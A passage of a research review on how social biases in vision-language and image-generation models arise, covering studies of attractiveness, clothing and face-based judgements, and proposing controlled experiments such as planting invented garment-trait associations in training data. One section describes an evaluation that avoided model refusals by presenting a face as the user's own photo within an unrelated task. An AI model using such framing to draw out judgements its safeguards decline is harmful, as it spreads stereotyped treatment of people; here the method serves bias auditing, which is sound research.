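Here *p* is the word's pleasantness, *a* is its general closeness to portraits, *β* is how strongly the portrait is associated with pleasant words, and *ε* is everything else. The effect size and the average pleasantness of the retrieved words both rise with *β*. If *ε* were zero, ranking the portraits by either measure would give almost the same order. The correlation therefore mainly shows that the model's associations with 50 extreme words are a good guide to its associations with the rest of the dictionary. That is useful to an auditor, but it is weak evidence that two separate processes are linked.

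Ghate and colleagues reply that the correlations differ between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved general pictures for phrases naming a group, the correlation was 0.51 for Asian men and 0.86 for white women. Such differences rule out a mathematical identity, but they could arise simply because effect sizes vary less among the phrases for some groups. The model retrieved 500 pictures from a set of only 900, far more than a user would look at.

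Each correlation also compares people only within one group. Among Black women, for example, the portraits most strongly associated with unpleasant words retrieve the most unpleasant words, but this does not show whether Black women fare worse than white women. The group averages are more relevant to that question, and on a standardised scale they were −1.43 for Black women, −1.31 for Black men, about 0.45 for white men and women, and 1.21 for Asian women. But these averages combine tests that used portraits with tests that used group names. In the larger study of 131 CLIP models, photographs of African American faces were on average closer to pleasant words than photographs of European American faces.

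Altering the embeddings is a more direct test. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) reports that changing either CLIP's image encoder or its text encoder significantly lowered MaxSkew, which measures imbalance among the top search results. Changing both encoders gave scores between those of the two single changes, so the effects were not additive. In search, the embeddings determine the ranking almost by definition, since the ranking has no other input. Researchers have to find out which associations are strong enough, relative to everything else in the pictures, to affect the top results.

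### From a prompt to a generated face

In an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder, often taken from CLIP, turns the prompt into embeddings. A second network starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by those embeddings, until a picture remains. This network is also trained on captioned images, so a stereotype in the picture may come from the text encoder, the second network's training data, or both.

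In 2024, Wolfe and colleagues tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on the 34 attributes they had used for CLIP. For each attribute they generated 25 portraits of, for example, "someone who is trustworthy" and 25 of someone with the opposite trait. A separate image model, fitted to human ratings of 1,004 faces, then classified each portrait as having the trait or not. The score was F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of positive classifications that were right) and recall *R* (the share of positive portraits that the classifier found):

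$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Attribute | SDXL-Turbo | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Outdoors (a control) | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Happy | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Smart | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Trustworthy | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Wolfe and colleagues conclude that SDXL-Turbo reflects human impressions of attractiveness and, to a lesser extent, of who looks smart. The evidence supports the first conclusion well, but not the second. The F1 score for "smart" is slightly below 0.67, which a classifier would get by answering "yes" to every portrait (a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5). In the two older generators, even the outdoor control scored no better than this baseline, so their other scores are weak evidence. SDXL-Turbo's score for "trustworthy" means that its portraits of trustworthy people rarely looked trustworthy by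 human standards.

Attractiveness scored highest in SDXL-Turbo but ranked only sixteenth in CLIP for agreement with people. The text encoder alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Wolfe and colleagues point out that developers often give generators extra training to match users' taste in pictures.

They also compared SDXL-Turbo's portraits of white and Black people. The white portraits scored higher for looking dominant (an effect size of 1.75), electable (1.00), attractive (0.95) and happy (0.72), while the differences for "smart" and "trustworthy" were not significant. The white portraits also scored higher on the outdoor control, by 0.98, so differences in background or lighting may account for part of the gap in attractiveness.

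Later evidence is better for gender than for first impressions. In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues found that the share of women in LAION-400M's pictures for a word predicted the share of women in the pictures that early versions of Stable Diffusion made for it. Two benchmarks from 2026 provide some evidence about other generators, which their creators used to make test pictures. For one of them, *Edu-MMBias*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made portraits of students with DALL-E 3. Their checks rejected 10.5% of the pictures. Explicit stereotypes accounted for 14.1% of those rejections, or about 1.5% of all the pictures.

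Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, used the image generator Flux to draw people of different religions. Seven multimodal language models then chose which of two people belonged to a given religion, and were right 84.8% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so Flux must have drawn visible markers, probably including clothing. These findings show that newer generators turn social labels into visual conventions, but neither study traced the conventions to captions.

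### From a photograph to a verbal judgement

In a multimodal language model, an association may come from the image encoder or from the language model that processes its visual tokens. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) suggests that the more important source differs between models. It describes training one part of a model at a time to reduce gender bias. Training only the image encoder closed CLIP's gender gap on one test, while training only the text side reduced the gap to 0.01 in PaliGemma 2, a multimodal language model. A multimodal language model could therefore give biased answers even if its image encoder were unbiased.

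Attractiveness is a useful test of the whole route from learned associations to judgements because researchers can alter it without changing who is in the picture. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) used photographs of 462 people with neutral expressions and identical clothing, and made a second version of each with a beauty filter. Human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter. Seven open models chose between two descriptions of each person, such as "confident" and "insecure", in 91 scenarios. The researchers varied the order of the options and repeated each question, for a total of just over seven million prompts.

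The filter significantly changed a model's answers in 83.8% of scenarios on average, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 86.2%). For 33 pairs of positive and negative traits, the figure was 92.6% (94.8% in the abstract). In all but four of about 214 significant results for these traits, models assigned the positive trait to the filtered face more often. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the attractiveness halo effect.

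These percentages count scenarios and do not measure how much the answers changed. With 462 faces in each condition, even a fairly small shift can be statistically significant. The filter may also have made people look younger or healthier, so the models may not have been responding to beauty itself.

Gender had a clearer effect than race on the choice of occupation. In scenarios that set a stereotypically male job against a stereotypically female one, gender significantly affected 93.2% of the results, always in the stereotypical direction. For jobs linked with particular races, only 35.7% of the results were significant, though 93.3% of those followed the stereotype. The filter also strengthened gender effects in five of the seven models.

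### Clothes, beards and glasses

In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) tested narrower changes in appearance. They generated 500 faces and made about 50 versions of each, changing one feature at a time, which gave about 25,000 images in total. They reviewed 90% of the images by eye and used 15,726 of them in the evaluation. Six open models chose between a favourable and an unfavourable word for each person on 25 topics, such as "wealthy" or "poor" and "honest" or "fraudulent".

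For each altered face, the researchers calculated how much more or less often the model chose the favourable word:

$$\Delta_i=\phi_i(\text{altered face})-\phi_i(\text{original face})$$

Here *φ* is the share of a model's answers that were favourable on subject *i*. About 15 features produced nearly 80% of the total shift. Clothing had the largest effect, followed by facial hair, make-up and glasses. Worn or distressed clothes had a larger effect (a median shift of 0.167) than business clothes (0.121). But the clothing pictures showed the whole body, while the originals showed only the head and shoulders, so the change in framing may have contributed to the clothing effect.

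The effect also depended on the question. The average shift was 0.244 for "stylish" and 0.114 for "wealthy", but close to zero for "honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy". The shift for "wealthy" would raise the share of "wealthy" answers from 50% to about 61%. These figures seem to conflict with the halo effect that Gulati and colleagues found for nearly every positive trait, but a shift can be small but consistent, and a beauty filter may affect judgements of character more than glasses or a jacket do.

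A model would learn much of this pattern if captions described what people wear, since "stylish" and "luxury" often refer to visible things and "loyal" seldom does. However, Kolli and colleagues did not examine training data, and a language model could learn the link between suits and wealth from text alone.

Judgements of even the unaltered faces differed by group. The standard deviation between groups was 0.075 for age and 0.069 for body type, compared with 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender. Post-training may have reduced the differences for ethnicity and gender more than those for age and body type, but the same order could also result if the generated faces showed some features more clearly than others.

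### Judgements that no face can support

A model can treat groups equally and still judge people by their faces. In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) gave eight models 1,505 real photographs of faces and 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare. Some questions stated the relevant facts, for example that a candidate was qualified. Others asked for something a face cannot show, such as whether a person was more likely to be a doctor or a nurse, so the right answer was "cannot tell".

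| Model | Right answers | Unsupported answers | Largest group gap in unsupported answers | Free-text answers flagged as biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 5.4% | 7.1 points | 12.2% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 7.8% | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 6.9% | 4.4 points | 1.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 82.2% | 9.3 points | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 21.9% | 99.0% | 0.7 points | 14.6% |

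Llama 3.2 Vision had the smallest gap between groups because it guessed about nearly everyone. It would have scored well on a test that measured only differences between groups. Results also depended on the answer format. GPT-5.2 got fewer multiple-choice questions right than InternVL3, but its free text was far less biased, as judged by another language model.

A small gap can also produce a large ratio. InternVL3 gave an unfavourable answer about health, such as "sick" or "urgent", to 0.9% of questions about Black people and 0.1% of those about Asian people, which Khazaie and colleagues report as a ninefold difference. But the set has only 171 Asian faces, with six questions per face counting towards this rate, so 0.1% is about one answer in 1,026, and a second would have halved the ratio.

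### How post-training can hide an association

Post-training can teach a model to decline a question without changing which answer it would otherwise prefer. A language model gives each possible answer a score *z*, and the odds between two answers depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{P(\text{woman})}{P(\text{man})}=e^{\,z_{\text{woman}}-z_{\text{man}}}$$

Suppose a model is asked which of two people is the secretary, and it gives the woman a probability of 60%, the man 20% and "unknown" 20%. Post-training then raises the score of "unknown" until its probability reaches 90%. The woman falls to 7.5% and the man to 2.5%, so the stereotyped answer rarely appears, but the odds between them are still three to one. If a researcher forbids "unknown", or something in the input makes the model less likely to choose it, the stereotyped answer becomes common again. Post-training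 could instead weaken the association by bringing the woman's and man's scores closer together. Either change could produce a low rate of biased answers.

*Melange* compares models' answers to the same questions in text and in pictures. Its scenarios come from BBQ, a 2022 text benchmark. In one of them, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is who was the secretary. Nothing in the story settles it, so "unknown" is always the right answer. Rezaei and colleagues turned 12,640 such scenarios into 126,400 pictures and tested 23 open models on both forms. They measured fairness as the share of "unknown" answers.

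Fairness scores were 0.291 lower on average when the people appeared in a picture instead of in words. Every model's score fell, by between 0.098 for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model and 0.525 for InternVL3.5-38B. Both of these models had scored above 0.9 in text, so a good result in text did not predict a good result with pictures.

In a separate test, seven of the models correctly identified which person had the relevant characteristic, such as being older or looking wealthier, 90% to 95% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision was as reliable at this as the others but answered "unknown" less than 10% of the time.

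The figures suggest that pictures mainly made the models less cautious, rather than strengthening their stereotypes. The average share of "unknown" answers fell from about 79% with text to 50% with pictures, so the models guessed much more often. Among the remaining answers, the stereotypical share was lower with pictures (73%) than with text (85%). Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that, across all answers, stereotypical ones rose from 18% to 36% and ones that contradicted the stereotype rose from 3% to 14%.

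The two forms of the test also differ in ways unrelated to post-training. The picture version dropped the written story and asked about the person "on the left" or "on the right". Adding back a neutral description of the scene raised fairness by only 0.047 on average, so the missing story explains little of the gap. Familiarity may explain more, because BBQ has been public for years and models may have been trained on its questions.

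*Edu-MMBias* found a similar contrast in GPT-4o, which was asked to choose between two equally qualified students. Li and colleagues measured how far its choices departed from an even split. For race, the departure was 0.009 with written profiles and 0.187 with portraits. If the model never refused, a departure of 0.187 means it chose one side about 69% of the time. The departure also grew for social class (from 0.063 to 0.154) and health (from 0.045 to 0.128), while the effects for gender and hobbies stayed small.

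Simple copying of stereotypes does not easily explain the direction of some preferences. For example, most of the ten models in the study favoured students from poorer backgrounds. Li and colleagues suggest that the training data's stories about overcoming adversity may be responsible. Post-training against class prejudice could have the same effect.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's associations predicted its decisions, and found a correlation of about 0.73 across models and characteristics. Some models with nearly neutral associations still made biased choices. Emotional reactions, measured by whether a portrait affected the model's rating of a neutral picture shown after it, had a correlation of about zero with the decisions. The researchers measured associations through the models' answers and stated confidence, not through embeddings, so the result links two kinds of verbal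 behaviour but doesn't show what happens inside the model.

### When the photograph is not the subject

Many current models refuse direct questions about people in photographs. In their 2026 guardrail-agnostic evaluation, Hirota and colleagues avoided these refusals by presenting a face as the user's own photograph and giving the model an unrelated task, such as writing a story about an imaginary person, explaining a technical term or answering exam questions. None of the five models they checked refused.

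All 20 models evaluated gave different answers to different groups. For instance, GPT-4o's stories included more mechanics for users who looked male and more nurses for users who looked female. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average bias score for stories was 29.3 for the open models and 19.0 for the commercial ones. GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race. Chance alone would produce scores above zero, especially for jobs that appear in only a few stories, but it would not repeatedly produce differences that match familiar stereotypes.

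GPT-5 refused up to 97% of the sampled questions on older benchmarks, yet a face still influenced its stories when the prompt didn't ask about it. This is good evidence that a model can refuse such questions and still hold an association. Safety training only partly explains the lower bias scores of commercial models, because Gemma 3, whose developers report such training, often scored worse than open models without it. A model's bias in one task also barely predicted its bias in another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. Those correlations should have been higher if a single stored association controlled all three tasks.

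### Why fine-tuning can break the link

The strongest contrary evidence comes from text-only language models trained further (fine-tuned) for a particular task. According to Ghate and colleagues' review of earlier research, Steed and colleagues (2022) found that reducing a language model's bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce discriminatory results afterwards. Cao and colleagues (2022) found only a weak correlation between bias measured inside language models and bias in their task results. For vision-language models, Cabello and colleagues likewise found that bias measured inside a model did not consistently match its bias after fine-tuning, although gender-neutral training reduced differences in performance between groups.

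Fine-tuning data contain associations of their own. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on past hiring decisions in which managers invited 30% of the men and 15% of the women to interviews. With enough examples, the model will reproduce that gap whether or not it linked men with competence beforehand. The original association then matters mainly in cases the new data do not cover. Noisy tests of association could also produce weak correlations, since they cannot predict anything well.

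Ghate and colleagues argue that their results differ because they tested models without fine-tuning. Their explanation is reasonable, and it limits how far the correlation of 0.83 applies. An association in CLIP's embeddings should be a good guide to how a search engine behaves when it uses those embeddings unchanged, but a worse guide to how a multimodal language model behaves, because its developers have trained it on millions of further examples after attaching the encoder.

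### Links shown within one system

A complete study would change how captions describe a group, then show in the same model that the association changed and that a judgement changed with it. The evidence for each route covers different parts of these steps.

| Route | From training pairs to association | From association to result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Rebalancing WebLI weakened links between gender and occupation | Altering CLIP's encoders changed the balance of search results |
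| Generated images | Only correlations between caption data and generated pictures | No test that separates the text encoder from the generator's own training |
| Verbal answers | No rebalancing experiment on social judgements | Altering gender signals inside Qwen2-VL changed its guesses about gender |

The evidence that learned associations reach a model's judgements is closest to complete for search. In the WebLI experiment, the rebalanced SigLIP model chose between photographs of a man and a woman to match words such as "nurse", which amounts to a search of two pictures. Changing the training pairs changed those choices, although most of the gender gap remained. The experiment covered only gender and occupation.

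For verbal answers, the nearest equivalent is an experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which training a captioning model on captions from different languages changed which objects and relations it mentioned when describing the same pictures. The studies of attractiveness, wealth, crime and trustworthiness all tested finished models, so they show that a face affects the answer but not which training data caused this.

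## What experiments would tell the explanations apart?

A finished model shows the combined effect of its pictures, captions, text and post-training. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and hold the rest fixed. Five experiments could do this. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation alone accounted for an association.

| Explanation | Plant an invented association | Reassign trait words | Train with and without captions | Use two cultures' captions | Cross captions with language models |
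|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | Link grows with the dose | Gap shrinks, then reverses | Gap is larger with captions | Models differ where captions differ | Gap depends on the captions |
| Images alone | No link at any dose | Gap stays the same | Same gap in both, none in an untrained network | No difference | Same gap in every version |
| Language model | No link at any dose | No gap in any version | No gap in either | No gap in either | Gap depends on the language model |
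| Post-training | No link at any dose | No gap in any version | No gap in either | No gap in either | Gap changes after post-training |
| Measurement error | Same score at every dose | Gap stays the same | Same gap in both and in an untrained network | No difference | Gap changes with the test photographs |

Only the last experiment includes a separate language model and post-training, so an association that came only from those sources should not appear in the other experiments. Several causes may act together, so the experiments should be designed to estimate how much each contributes.

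### Plant a harmless association

Researchers could invent a garment, such as a half-cape with one green sleeve, and link it to a trait that a photograph cannot show, such as punctuality. Starting with 10 million image-text pairs, of which 2 million show people, they could edit the garment onto 10,000 of those people, spread evenly across genders, races, ages and settings. They could then insert "punctual" into 20,000 captions of people and vary how many of those captions belong to pictures of the garment. No caption would mention the garment.

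Every version of the dataset has the same pictures and uses "punctual" equally often. The theory of contrastive training therefore gives a numerical prediction. The ideal score for "punctual" is higher for people in the garment by the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates:

| "Punctual" in captions of the garment | "Punctual" in captions of other people | Predicted score gap | Predicted cosine gap |
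|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 0.98% | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| 16% | 0.92% | 2.9 | 0.029 |
| 64% | 0.68% | 4.5 | 0.045 |

The last column assumes a temperature of 0.01. A real encoder will probably fall short of these figures, but the gap should grow with the dose.

A second series would keep the rate at 16% and vary the number of garment pictures to find out how many examples the model needs. Tenfold steps (100, 1,000 and 10,000) make sense because *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that CLIP's success at matching a concept rises by the same amount each time the concept becomes ten times as frequent in the training data.

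The test needs new photographs, ideally of real people wearing a sewn copy of the garment and of the same people in the same pose without it. For each picture, the researchers would take the cosine with "a photo of a punctual person" and subtract the cosine with a neutral caption, then compare the two results. Half of the training runs could use a different garment, to rule out a chance resemblance between the garment and the word "punctual".

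The model might link "punctual" with traces of the image-editing software. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) reports a strong shortcut of this kind. When each image and its caption carried a matching artificial mark, CLIP relied on the marks and suppressed features it had learned earlier. Marks on only the images or only the captions did not cause this harm. The experimenters should therefore use the same software to repaint ordinary clothes on many other people, so that editing traces do not predict the word.

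The same set-up can measure how far an association spreads to proxies, which are features that merely accompany its source. In a further version, 80% of the people wearing the garment would be standing in gardens. If people in gardens then match "punctual" more closely even without the garment, the size of the increase measures how far the association has spread.

The closest study with images is the camera experiment by Stojnić and colleagues, which varied the strength of a link but did not involve traits or social judgements. Researchers have more often inserted invented material into text. *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) describes inserting causal relations between made-up words such as "blaonge" up to 1,000 times each. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports 25 runs that combined three kinds of inserted data with four amounts and two schedules,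 using randomly chosen samples as a control. Neither text experiment shows how a model comes to associate a word with a kind of person in a picture.

### Reassign the trait words

A planted garment would show only that captions can create an association. To test whether they created an existing one, researchers could keep every picture and swap trait words between captions. For example, if a woman's caption says "a gentle teacher" and a man's says "a strict teacher", they would swap the adjectives. Girrbach and colleagues' labels for LAION-400M would help them find suitable captions. Gender is the best place to start, because its labels are more reliable than those for race.

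The experiment needs four versions of the data:

- **Original:** the captions stay as they are.
- **Even:** each trait word appears at the same rate with women and men.
- **Swapped:** women get the men's rate for each word, and men get the women's.
- **Sham:** words move between captions just as often, but only from woman to woman or from man to man.

The sham version is necessary because moving words makes some captions less accurate, which could weaken associations by itself. If the sham and original models differ, the sham model is the right baseline.

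Suppose the association test for "gentle" gives an effect size of 0.60 in the original model and −0.10 in the swapped one. These are invented numbers. If the effects simply add up, the part that follows the words, *c*, and the part that remains, *r*, are

$$c=\frac{0.60-(-0.10)}{2}=0.35,\qquad r=\frac{0.60+(-0.10)}{2}=0.25$$

The even version should have an effect size of about 0.25. A very different result would mean that the effects are not additive.

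The remainder may come from the images, from measurement error, or from captions that the researchers did not change. Captions of women might still include "tender" and "soft", so the exchange should cover whole families of related words. Wrong gender labels would also make *c* too small.

"Trustworthy" needs separate handling because models may have learned to associate the word with smiling. Swapping it only between people with similar expressions would keep its link with smiling while removing its link with gender. Comparing this version with one that swaps the word regardless of expression would show how much of the gender gap depends on smiling.

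Alabdulmohsin and colleagues came closest by rebalancing WebLI, but they removed whole image-caption pairs, which changed the mix of images as well as captions. They also studied occupations, not character traits.

### Train with and without captions on the same pictures

Liu and colleagues have already trained matched versions of CLIP and the image-only model DINO, but did not measure judgements of people. These are difficult to measure in DINO because it cannot compare a face with the word "dangerous".

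One solution is to fit a formula that predicts human ratings from each model's embeddings, but success would show only that the embeddings contain the relevant visual cues. Another is to attach each encoder to a language model, as Liu and colleagues did with LLaVA to test general abilities. But the language model would add its own associations.

A better method is to freeze both image encoders and train a new text network for each, using captioned pictures with no people in the images or captions. The text network could learn "dangerous" from cliffs and snakes, and "gentle" from slopes and rabbits. The researchers would then test both models on faces. If Middle Eastern faces match "dangerous" more closely than other faces do, the image encoder must already represent those faces as more like dangerous things, because no caption in this step linked the two. The method will not work for words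 such as "trustworthy" if they rarely describe anything but people and companies.

Two more encoders would make the comparison much more informative. One is an untrained encoder, given a text network in the same way, which would reveal gaps that come from brightness or other features of the test photographs. The other is a CLIP model trained on the same pictures, with trait words, occupations and group names removed from the captions. It would differ from the other CLIP model only in what the captions say about people, whereas a difference between CLIP and DINO could come from either the use of captions or the training method.

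### Have two cultures caption the same pictures

The two communities should write in the same language to avoid translation and differences in grammar. People in India and Nigeria, for example, often write in English. Each community would caption the same 300,000 pictures, with each writer contributing only a few dozen captions. The instructions should ask people what they would write if they were posting the picture, because asking for a plain description would discourage the judgements the experiment is meant to study.

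Other members of each community would rate a separate set of faces for traits. Their ratings would show whether the captions reflect the community's wider opinions or only its habits of writing. Before any training, the researchers would list the groups and traits on which the communities' captions differ and those on which they agree.

Three hundred thousand image-caption pairs are too few to train a good encoder from scratch. The researchers could train one encoder on millions of pairs without people, then train a separate copy of it on each community's captions. They should also train two copies on separate halves of one community's captions. Differences between the communities' models count as cultural only if they are larger than the differences between those two copies.

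The training experiment by Ye and colleagues comes closest to this design, but it measured what the models mentioned rather than how they judged people. *SoS* (2026), an analysis of image generators, found that stereotypes varied with both the language of the prompt and the model. It compared models that were already trained, so the differences could come from the pictures, the captions or the text encoder.

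### Cross captions with language models

To separate what a multimodal language model learns from captions and from text, researchers could train one encoder on captions that link women with the word "caring" and another on captions without that link. They would also train two language models on versions of the same text, one with the link and one without. Pairing each encoder with each language model gives four models, which would all receive identical post-training.

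In the test, each model compares two edited versions of one photograph, one with a woman and one with a man, and chooses which person is more caring. The table gives invented percentages for how often each model chooses the woman. An unbiased model would choose her 50% of the time.

| Captions | Language model's text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Balanced | 54% | 53% |
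| Linked | Balanced | 62% | 56% |
| Balanced | Linked | 64% | 55% |
| Linked | Linked | 84% | 62% |

Before post-training, linked captions raise the figure by 8 points when the language model is balanced (62 − 54) and by 20 points when it is linked (84 − 64), so the main effect of captions is the average, 14 points. A linked language model raises the figure by 10 points when the captions are balanced (64 − 54) and by 22 points when they are linked (84 − 62), so its main effect is 16 points.

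The interaction is the difference between the two caption effects, 20 − 8 = 12 points, which means captions have a larger effect when the language model already has the association. Together, captions and text add 30 points to the balanced model's 54%. Captions alone would add 8 and text alone would add 10, while the other 12 appear only when both are present. Those 12 points can't be divided between captions and text, so there is no single answer here to what share of the bias came from captions.

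An interaction can also result from the choice of scale, since a change of 10 percentage points is a larger change in odds near 100% than near 50%. Converting the figures to log odds checks for this. The caption effect is then 0.33 with the balanced language model and 1.08 with the linked one, so this interaction does not depend on using percentages.

The fully balanced model still chooses the woman 54% of the time. This could come from the images, the test or links that the researchers missed. A new set of photographs would help distinguish these causes.

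After post-training, the average falls from 66% to 56.5%, the main effect of captions falls to 5 points, and the main effect of the language model and the interaction each fall to 4. But post-training may only have taught the models to avoid obvious stereotypes, so the researchers should record refusals separately and include a test that does not ask about the person directly, such as writing a story for the person pictured. They should also give copies of the four models the same amount of extra training on unrelated material, since any further training might weaken an association.

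*VTK-Bench* (2026) offers a useful extra measure. Its questions have different answers depending on whether a model relies on the picture, the accompanying text or its prior knowledge. The probabilities the model gives those answers show how much support each source has, even when the final answer stays the same.

The closest study is by Ananthram and colleagues, who combined two language models with English and machine-translated Chinese captions but did not compare the models before and after post-training. *From Global to Local* tested 29 CLIP models as parts of larger systems and found no consistent relation between bias in the encoder and bias in the answers. The encoders' representations became more alike when the researchers adapted them to a frozen language model. A crossed experiment should therefore measure the association in the encoder before and after this adaptation. Otherwise,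 a small caption effect could mean either that the encoder learned little from the captions or that later training erased what it had learned.

### How many runs, and how large?

Training the same model twice on the same data gives different results, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that researchers should ask how a change in the data shifts the whole distribution of results across runs. Measuring that shift requires more than one run per condition.

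The crossed experiment shows why the number of runs matters. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation *σ*, and each of the four models has *n* runs, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{main}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{interaction}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of 4 points and five runs, the standard error is 1.8 points for a main effect and 3.6 for the interaction. The 12-point interaction would be clearly detectable, but the 4 points left after post-training could easily be due to chance. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs.

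Small models take relatively little compute to train. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on four A100 processors over three days, or 288 processor-hours. If each run took that long, five runs at each of four doses of the planted association would take about 5,800 processor-hours. Liu and colleagues estimate that the original CLIP took 73,000 processor-hours on older V100s.

Researchers can also plant many garments in one run, each with its own trait and dose. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) takes this approach with a language model of about a billion parameters. In one of its experiments, 0.003% of the training data was roughly enough for the model to learn one fictional text. The same share of 10 million pairs would be 300, though a caption contains much less information than a text. A few runs with one garment each would show whether the planted associations interfere with one another.

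Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Hall and colleagues found that amplification can change with model size, and Sarridis and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better (a correlation of 0.48) on a test with one misleading feature. The experiments therefore need at least two model sizes, and one larger run should repeat the most important comparison.

### Fixing the predictions in advance

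With dozens of traits, several groups and more than one set of photographs, some result will always seem to support a favoured explanation. Researchers can guard against this by publishing their predictions before they train the models. In the experiment with reassigned words, they might predict that the average effect size will be at least 0.2 lower for the swapped version than for the sham version, and state that a drop of less than 0.05 would count against captions as a major cause. They should also name the test photographs and list the proxies they plan to measure.

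The plan should include checks that the intervention worked, because a failed prediction means little if it didn't. Human labels on a sample of the new captions can show whether they have the intended rates, and a separate test can show whether the model recognises the invented garment. Without that test, a missing effect might only mean that the model never learned to recognise the garment.

*Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of language-model training with 32 runs, provides an example of fixing the main comparisons before doing any confirmatory runs. After seeing the results, the researcher changed the interpretation from true and false stories to attested and fabricated ones, but kept the same comparison, measure and statistical test. The paper reports this change.

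### What training-data attribution could add

All five experiments test causes that researchers have already thought of. Training-data attribution works in the other direction. It starts with a model's output and estimates which training examples caused it. The output can be an association, such as the difference between women's and men's average cosines with "nurse". If *f* is that difference and *w* is the weight of a training pair, the estimated effect of removing a set of pairs *S* is

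$$f_{\text{without }S}-f_{\text{original}}\approx-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

Researchers could then see whether the most influential pairs contain captions about nurses, pictures of uniforms or something unexpected. This might reveal proxies they would not have thought to list in advance.

Contrastive encoders complicate the calculation because each pair serves both as a correct match and as a wrong answer for the other pairs in its batch. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) proposes a method that estimates the effects of these two roles separately. The paper compares the method with actual retraining on small datasets, using a CLIP model that was only fine-tuned. On one dataset of food pictures, the method gave 84.87% accuracy after the removal of a random tenth of the data, and retraining gave 84.93%. But retraining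 gave almost the same accuracy after the removal of examples rated valuable (84.80%) or harmful (84.83%). The choice of examples hardly affected accuracy, so the close match is weak evidence for the method.

*TRAK* (2023) ran a stronger test on CLIP models trained from scratch on COCO. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, it removed the 400 training examples that its method rated most helpful, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained. The cosine similarity between the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.11 after removing the 400 most similar examples. The method can find examples that matter for a particular pair, but a link between a group and a word may depend on small contributions from millions of training pairs.

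*TRAK* also gives a reason not to rely on captions that openly state a stereotype, since a model does not always learn an idea from the examples that express it. In a language model, removing the texts that stated a fact reduced accuracy on that fact by 12%, while removing the texts the method chose reduced it by 34%.

*MAGIC* (2025), a newer and more exact method, calculates influence by working backwards through the whole training run, and its predictions match retraining almost perfectly on standard measures. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out that MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every prediction. They reduced the computation by measuring combinations of predictions, and tested this on a small image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. The amount of computation may be less of a problem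 for social associations, because the average gap between two groups is a single number and would need only one pass.

The evidence that such methods suit contrastive training is so far indirect. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) used gradients through CLIP's training to choose better data for a standard benchmark. This improved on the previous best method by about as much as that method had improved on random selection. The result shows that the gradients contain useful information about accuracy, but it does not test whether they can be used to predict a change in a stereotype.

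Other recent methods try to identify which part of an example mattered. *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing one kind of data from a single example, such as the satellite image from a record used to predict traffic accidents. In principle, this could separate a caption's influence from its picture's, but CLIP's loss needs both, so removing the caption removes the whole pair.

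In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace the answers of multimodal language models to phrases and image regions in the training examples. Removing the picture from a question could nearly reverse the ranking of influential examples (rank correlation as low as −0.80). When they removed the 256 features that their method rated most influential, 38.3% of one model's answers changed, compared with 8.3% when they removed the most active features. The answers therefore depend on those influential features, but showing that particular examples created them would require changing the training data.

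The planted garment would be a good test for all of these methods, because the researchers know which pairs carry the association. A reliable method should rank those pairs near the top and predict how much the link with "punctual" weakens when half of them are removed.
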